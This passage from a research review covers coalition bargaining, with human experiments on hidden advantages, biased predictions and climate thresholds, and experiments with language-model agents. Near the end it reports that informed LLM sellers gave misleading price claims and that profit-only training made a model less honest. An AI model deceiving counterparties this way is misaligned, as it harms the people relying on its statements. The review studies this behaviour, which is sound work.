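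The scenario approach avoids the problem differently. As Pantazis and colleagues point out, it considers every coalition and treats only the values as random. If the division is stable in an outcome, no coalition can gain by leaving, even one that searches for the best moment to leave. But each record must include the value of every coalition, which means over a million numbers for 20 agents. The risk also builds up if the agreement has to last. Even if the risk of a departure is limited to 1.2 per cent per outcome, the chance of at least one departure over 20 independent outcomes can reach 22 per cent.

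Lowering ε enough to solve the problem takes a large number of records. To rule out every departure among a million equally likely coalitions, ε would have to be below one in a million, and the analyst would need more records than there are coalitions.

Knowing something about how agents work together can greatly reduce the data needed. If each agent adds more to larger coalitions, as Tran and colleagues assume, their method can find an agreement that no group of 20 agents would gain by leaving, and it tests only 381 coalitions, each many times. Without such knowledge, the analyst has to test every coalition that might be able to form, since an untested one could earn any amount.

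## Experiments with people and language-model agents

The methods described so far assume that agents compare agreements consistently and use private information to their own advantage. Neither assumption always holds in experiments. People who hide an advantage sometimes end up worse off, and people who study the same evidence can draw such different conclusions that they fail to reach an agreement. Language models often change their answer when researchers ask them twice which coalition they prefer.

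### Hiding an advantage from possible partners

*Honesty pays* (van Beest, Steinel and Murnighan, 2011) reports three experiments that provide the most direct evidence about people and coalitions. In the first, 102 Dutch students bargained in groups of three as landowners. Student A owned three hectares, and B and C owned two each. A developer would pay ten chips for at least four hectares, so any two could sell together but nobody could sell alone. The rules didn't allow all three to sell together.

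Each chip was worth €2 to A but €1 to B and C. In half the groups, everyone knew this. In the other half, only A knew, and B and C assumed the chips were worth €1 to everyone. In each round, every student proposed a partner and a division of the chips, and then chose one of the three proposals. A pair formed when both its members chose the same proposal.

A's extra hectare is useless, because B and C can sell without it. But the better exchange rate lets A offer B six chips, more than the five B would get from an equal split with C, and still earn €8 from the other four.

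| | Only A knew | Everyone knew |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in which A was in the winning pair | 3 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Proposals by B and C that included A | 1 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| A's average offer to a partner | 4.8 chips | 5.5 chips |
| A's average earnings | €1.53 | €5.76 |
| B's average earnings | €5.12 | €4.47 |
| C's average earnings | €4.12 | €2.65 |

When A was in the winning pair, A earned just under €9 on average in both conditions. Almost all of the difference in A's earnings therefore came from how often the others left A out.

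A could have offered six chips without explaining why, so secrecy didn't make this result inevitable. But only 4 of the 17 A's offered a partner more than five chips when their exchange rate was secret, compared with 12 of 17 when everyone knew it. Perhaps they bargained as if they faced a single partner, who would have had no one else to make a deal with.

In this experiment, B and C were wrong about A's payoff, but everyone knew that a pair would receive ten chips. The experiment therefore tests how people use private information about their own payoffs, but not how they respond to uncertainty about a coalition's value. It also can't test the core, because the core is empty. Whichever pair forms, the student left out can offer a member of that pair more and still gain.

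#### Who tells the truth

In the second experiment, all 91 students played A. They had 20 chips to divide, each worth €1.50 to them and €1 to the others. Before making an offer, they could reveal their exchange rate, claim it was the same as everyone else's, or send no message. Eighteen told the truth, 23 lied, and 50 sent no message.

The truth-tellers offered their partner 10 chips on average, the liars 8.9 and the silent students 8.2. Eight of the truth-tellers offered more than half the chips, and none of the other 73 students did. Students who said they cared about the others' payoffs were more likely to tell the truth and made larger offers.

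In the third experiment, students had to choose between the truth and the lie. They were first sorted by questionnaire into those who preferred equal or jointly large payoffs and those who put their own payoff first. In the first group 60 per cent told the truth, and in the second 34 per cent. Van Beest and colleagues also asked some students to imagine whom they would join if they were B or C. In the first group, 72 per cent of the students asked to do this told the truth, compared with 50 per cent of the others. In the second group, the figures were 26 and 44 per cent. The evidence for each of these changes is weak, but the two groups clearly responded differently.

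Van Beest and colleagues conclude that honesty is beneficial in coalition bargaining, but their results don't fully support this. In the second and third experiments, a computer accepted every offer, so telling the truth couldn't get a student into more coalitions. In the first, the researchers announced A's exchange rate, so B and C had no reason to doubt it, but they might not believe it if A announced it. Disclosure also has a disadvantage, since B players who knew the exchange rate offered A only 4.2 chips on average but offered C five. All the students played only once and might have made better offers with practice.

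### Different predictions from the same evidence

Agents may disagree about a reward because they have seen different evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ruled out this explanation by giving both sides of a dispute the same 27 pages of documents. In each of 49 pairs of business students, one student played a plaintiff who had sued the other for $100,000 after a road accident. After reading the documents, each student privately predicted what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus if the prediction was accurate.

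The pairs had 30 minutes to settle, and the judge's decision applied if they didn't. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay. The plaintiff's prediction was higher than the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that didn't.

The theory of optimism and delay would lead us to expect this, but the participants' predictions alone don't explain the failures. A pair that never settled paid at least $50,000 in fees between them, more than the average gap in their predictions. Two risk-neutral people with that gap would still have gained by settling at the start. The pairs that failed to settle may have waited for the other side to give in, or refused a settlement that seemed unfair. Every five minutes of delay reduced the fees they could still save by $10,000, so if they held out, there would soon have been no settlement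 that suited both sides.

To find out whether biased predictions cause failures to settle, Babcock and colleagues asked the students in 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before they bargained. The average gap between predictions was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the other 26. Of the pairs that listed weaknesses, 96 per cent settled, compared with 65 per cent of the others, and they paid about half as much in legal fees. However, the students may also have taken the request as a hint that the researchers wanted a settlement. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

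The size of the bias is less certain. In a 1995 experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues found that pairs settled less often if they learned their roles before reading the documents rather than after. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They consider the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis shifted most of the weight to the hypothesis of no effect.

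The bias also appears outside lawsuits. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found biased judgments of fairness in a bargaining task where disagreement led to a costly strike. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports similar judgments in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

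#### Arguing about who contributed more

Partners in a new company, unlike the students in the lawsuit, create the money they divide, and they may disagree about who contributed more. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, studied this kind of disagreement with 190 participants at the University of Lausanne. Half took an easy general-knowledge quiz and half a hard one. People tend to overestimate their rank on an easy test and underestimate it on a hard one.

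The researchers then paired the participants at random. A pair had 39 Swiss francs to divide if its average rank was in the top half of its group, and 20 francs otherwise. The two learned which of them had done better, but not by how much. They got nothing if they didn't agree within ten minutes.

After the easy quiz, 15 per cent of the pairs (only about seven) failed to agree, compared with 4 per cent (about two) after the hard quiz. All the failures after the easy quiz were among pairs with 20 francs to divide, and 28 per cent of those pairs failed. The pairs with 39 francs disagreed more in their opening proposals, but they made larger concessions and all agreed in the end.

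More information doesn't always prevent such failures. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, studied bargaining over several issues at once. More information led to more agreements when there was little to gain, but it could also backfire, partly because bargainers took greater risks.

The experiments on biased predictions and overconfidence involved only two sides. They support the idea that optimists may reject an agreement that would benefit both. They don't show whether three optimistic founders would abandon a good company, because nobody could leave for another partner. Competition might make optimists more modest, since they could lose their place in a coalition, but they might also overestimate what they would get from a different one.

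### An uncertain loss or an uncertain threshold

Groups often have to reach a minimum level of effort to avoid a loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played such a game in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

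In some groups, the loss was equally likely to be any amount between €10 and €20. In others, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. A third set faced both kinds of uncertainty, and a fourth faced neither. Everyone knew the ranges. The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but they didn't have to keep their pledges.

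If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, each student can contribute 15 at a cost of €6. A student who expects the others to contribute 135 has a good reason to add the last 15, because this prevents a €15 loss. If the threshold is uncertain, no single contribution is decisive. Once the group has reached 100 chips, each additional chip lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. Including the €0.05 return, a chip that costs €1 brings its buyer €0.20 and the whole group €2. The group does best to contribute 200 chips, but each student would rather let the others pay.

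| What was uncertain | Chips pledged per group | Chips contributed per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm. The theory predicts this for risk-neutral students, because the average loss was still €15. Most of the students were risk-averse, but this had no discernible effect on their behavior.

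Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges unreliable. When students knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged. In each of the two groups that missed it, one student contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, at least three quarters of students contributed less than they had pledged. They still contributed, although the theory predicts they would contribute nothing, and many bought exactly the ten cheap chips.

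A smaller amount of uncertainty should not harm cooperation. With these payoffs, buying a €1 chip is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the loss by at least 6.3 percentage points. This requires the possible thresholds to lie within a range of about 16 chips, and the range in the experiment was 100. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction that there is such a dividing line and found that cooperation held up when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large.

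*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some experiments find that groups do better when they know how likely each possible threshold is, while others find no significant difference.

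In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the students all had the same information, couldn't exclude anyone and had no reward to divide by agreement. The results therefore show how shared uncertainty affects contributions within a fixed group, but not which coalitions people would form or whether the students would have signed a binding contract to contribute 20 chips each. Such a contract would have cost each student €1 after returns from the common pool, while contributing nothing cost them €15 on average.

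### How language models choose coalitions

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), six language-model agents formed teams to answer questions. Two agents used GPT-4, two Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, the agents stated whether they preferred to stay in their coalition or join another, and one of them could move. A run ended when no agent preferred to move or after 30 rounds.

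The researchers defined the value of a coalition with k members as

v(S) = M(S) − 0.15 · k^1.3,

where M(S) is the average, over the three skills, of the best score in the coalition. The second term is the cost of coordination. Members share the value equally.

The agents could see all the scores, so none of them had private information about ability. The experiment tests how well they compare coalitions, but it can't show whether they would exaggerate their abilities, because the researchers assumed that the agents stated their preferences truthfully.

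#### What structured prompting changed

The simplest prompt asked an agent directly which coalition it preferred. A second asked it to reason step by step, and a third method took a majority vote over several such attempts. The researchers' own prompt had the agent first list the members' abilities, then look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each coalition's performance, consider the coordination overhead and finally state a preference.

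| Method | Same preference when asked again | Runs that ended in a stable arrangement | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 64% | 41.8% | 72% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 58.4% | 75% |
| Majority of several attempts | 79% | 62.7% | 77% |
| Five-step prompt | 86% | 73.2% | 81% |

Each method had 400 runs. An arrangement counted as stable if it was Nash stable, meaning that no agent could gain by switching coalitions on its own. Random assignment produced a stable arrangement in 28.3 per cent of runs. With the five-step prompt, the share of stable arrangements fell from 82 per cent with four agents to 57 per cent with ten.

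Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than good judgment, because an agent that keeps changing its mind keeps moving. But their experiment can't separate the two effects. The five-step prompt made the agents' preferences both more consistent and closer to the value formula, and the two measures were almost perfectly correlated across the methods.

The agents also judged coalitions very differently from the formula. The first GPT-4 agent had scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, so it was worth 0.57 alone, but it would have received at most 0.19 in a pair. None of the other five could gain by joining anyone either, so the only stable arrangement under the formula is for all six to work alone. Yet the coalitions had about two members on average. The researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73.2 per cent describes the agents' stated preferences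 and doesn't show that they had found their best coalitions.

In one example, an agent estimated that its coalition of two was worth 0.42, with a coordination cost of 0.44, and put its own share at 0.14. An equal split would give it 0.21 before subtracting the cost and a negative amount after. The agent had no one to deceive, so this was an error in estimating value.

#### What the guarantee assumes

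Guo and colleagues prove that a stable arrangement exists if, among other conditions, agents can reliably tell apart coalitions of different value. This requires the agents' errors to be smaller than half the smallest difference in value, or about 0.04. The estimated errors were between 0.14 and 0.22, so the theorem doesn't apply to the agents in the experiment.

A second result gives a minimum probability of stability. The researchers count five difficult comparisons, which an agent answers consistently 86 per cent of the time, and ten easy ones, with 98 per cent consistency. They also estimate that consistent agents reach a stable arrangement 90 per cent of the time. This gives

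0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake. The 90 per cent figure also comes from the experiment. The theory alone guarantees only 38 per cent, which would lower the minimum probability from 35 to about 15 per cent.

### Language models with private prices

Experiments that hide values from language models have mostly used two agents, a buyer and a seller. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, with each model bargaining against itself over ten everyday goods. Each agent had a private limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. Both agents sent a message and a price in each of up to six rounds. If the buyer's price was at least as high as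 the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

The researchers varied whether each agent knew the other's limit or only the range it could fall in, and ran 80 negotiations per model in each condition. Standard theories of bargaining predict that when only one side is informed, that side will capture most of the gain. With all five models, the uninformed agent instead received between 58 and 70 per cent of the gain.

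Suppose a bag of rice is worth $1.80 to the seller and $2.40 to the buyer, and only the seller knows both figures. The seller could hold out for a price near $2.40, since the buyer would rather pay it than get nothing. But an uninformed buyer might open at $1.40 because it doesn't know this is below the seller's limit. In the experiment, uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's limit in about two thirds of negotiations, while informed agents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more. The informed agents clearly made poor use of what they knew, though this isn't a strict test of the standard theories, which assume somewhat different bargaining rules.

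The informed agents did try to mislead. One seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of the agents' messages on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (complete openness, even against the agent's own interest). Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. GLM 5.2 gave different scores but ranked the experiments by average honesty in almost the same order. Strategic misreporting was therefore common, but it didn't make up for weak bargaining.

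Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible. After training, it got better deals but was less honest. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, the sellers became aggressive and gained at the buyers' expense, and the two sides together gained less than untrained agents did. An organization that trains its agents only on profit may therefore make them more deceptive and reduce their combined gain.

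The untrained agents traded in at least 97.5 per cent of negotiations in every condition. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the agents could tell that a worthwhile deal existed. For rice, the seller's limit was always below $2.10 and the buyer's always above it.

Other experiments don't give agents this certainty from the start. *Who Should Know What? (2026)* draws costs and values between 20 and 100 and discards pairs with nothing to gain, without telling the agents. Agents who learn that a worthwhile deal exists, but nothing more, have less to fear from a refusal than agents who don't know whether one exists. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information (2026)*, neither agent knows whether any price would suit both, so a refusal may be the right decision.

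*When LLM Agents Negotiate (2026)* compares agents' behavior with a known equilibrium, which makes it easier to distinguish a strategic choice from a mistake. It covers 2,160 negotiations between buyers and suppliers, using nine models, and varies the buyer's demand, who makes the first offer and how patient the two sides are. The agents have to work out the equilibrium strategy themselves from prompts that give the rules and all the parameters.

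In all these negotiations, each agent has only one possible partner. A seller that hides its limit and asks for too much may lose a deal, but a third agent can't replace it, the way one replaced student A. Guo and colleagues' agents could choose among several partners, but they knew everyone's abilities. An experiment with at least three agents and private values would show whether language models make the same mistake as the students who hid their advantage and then offered too little.
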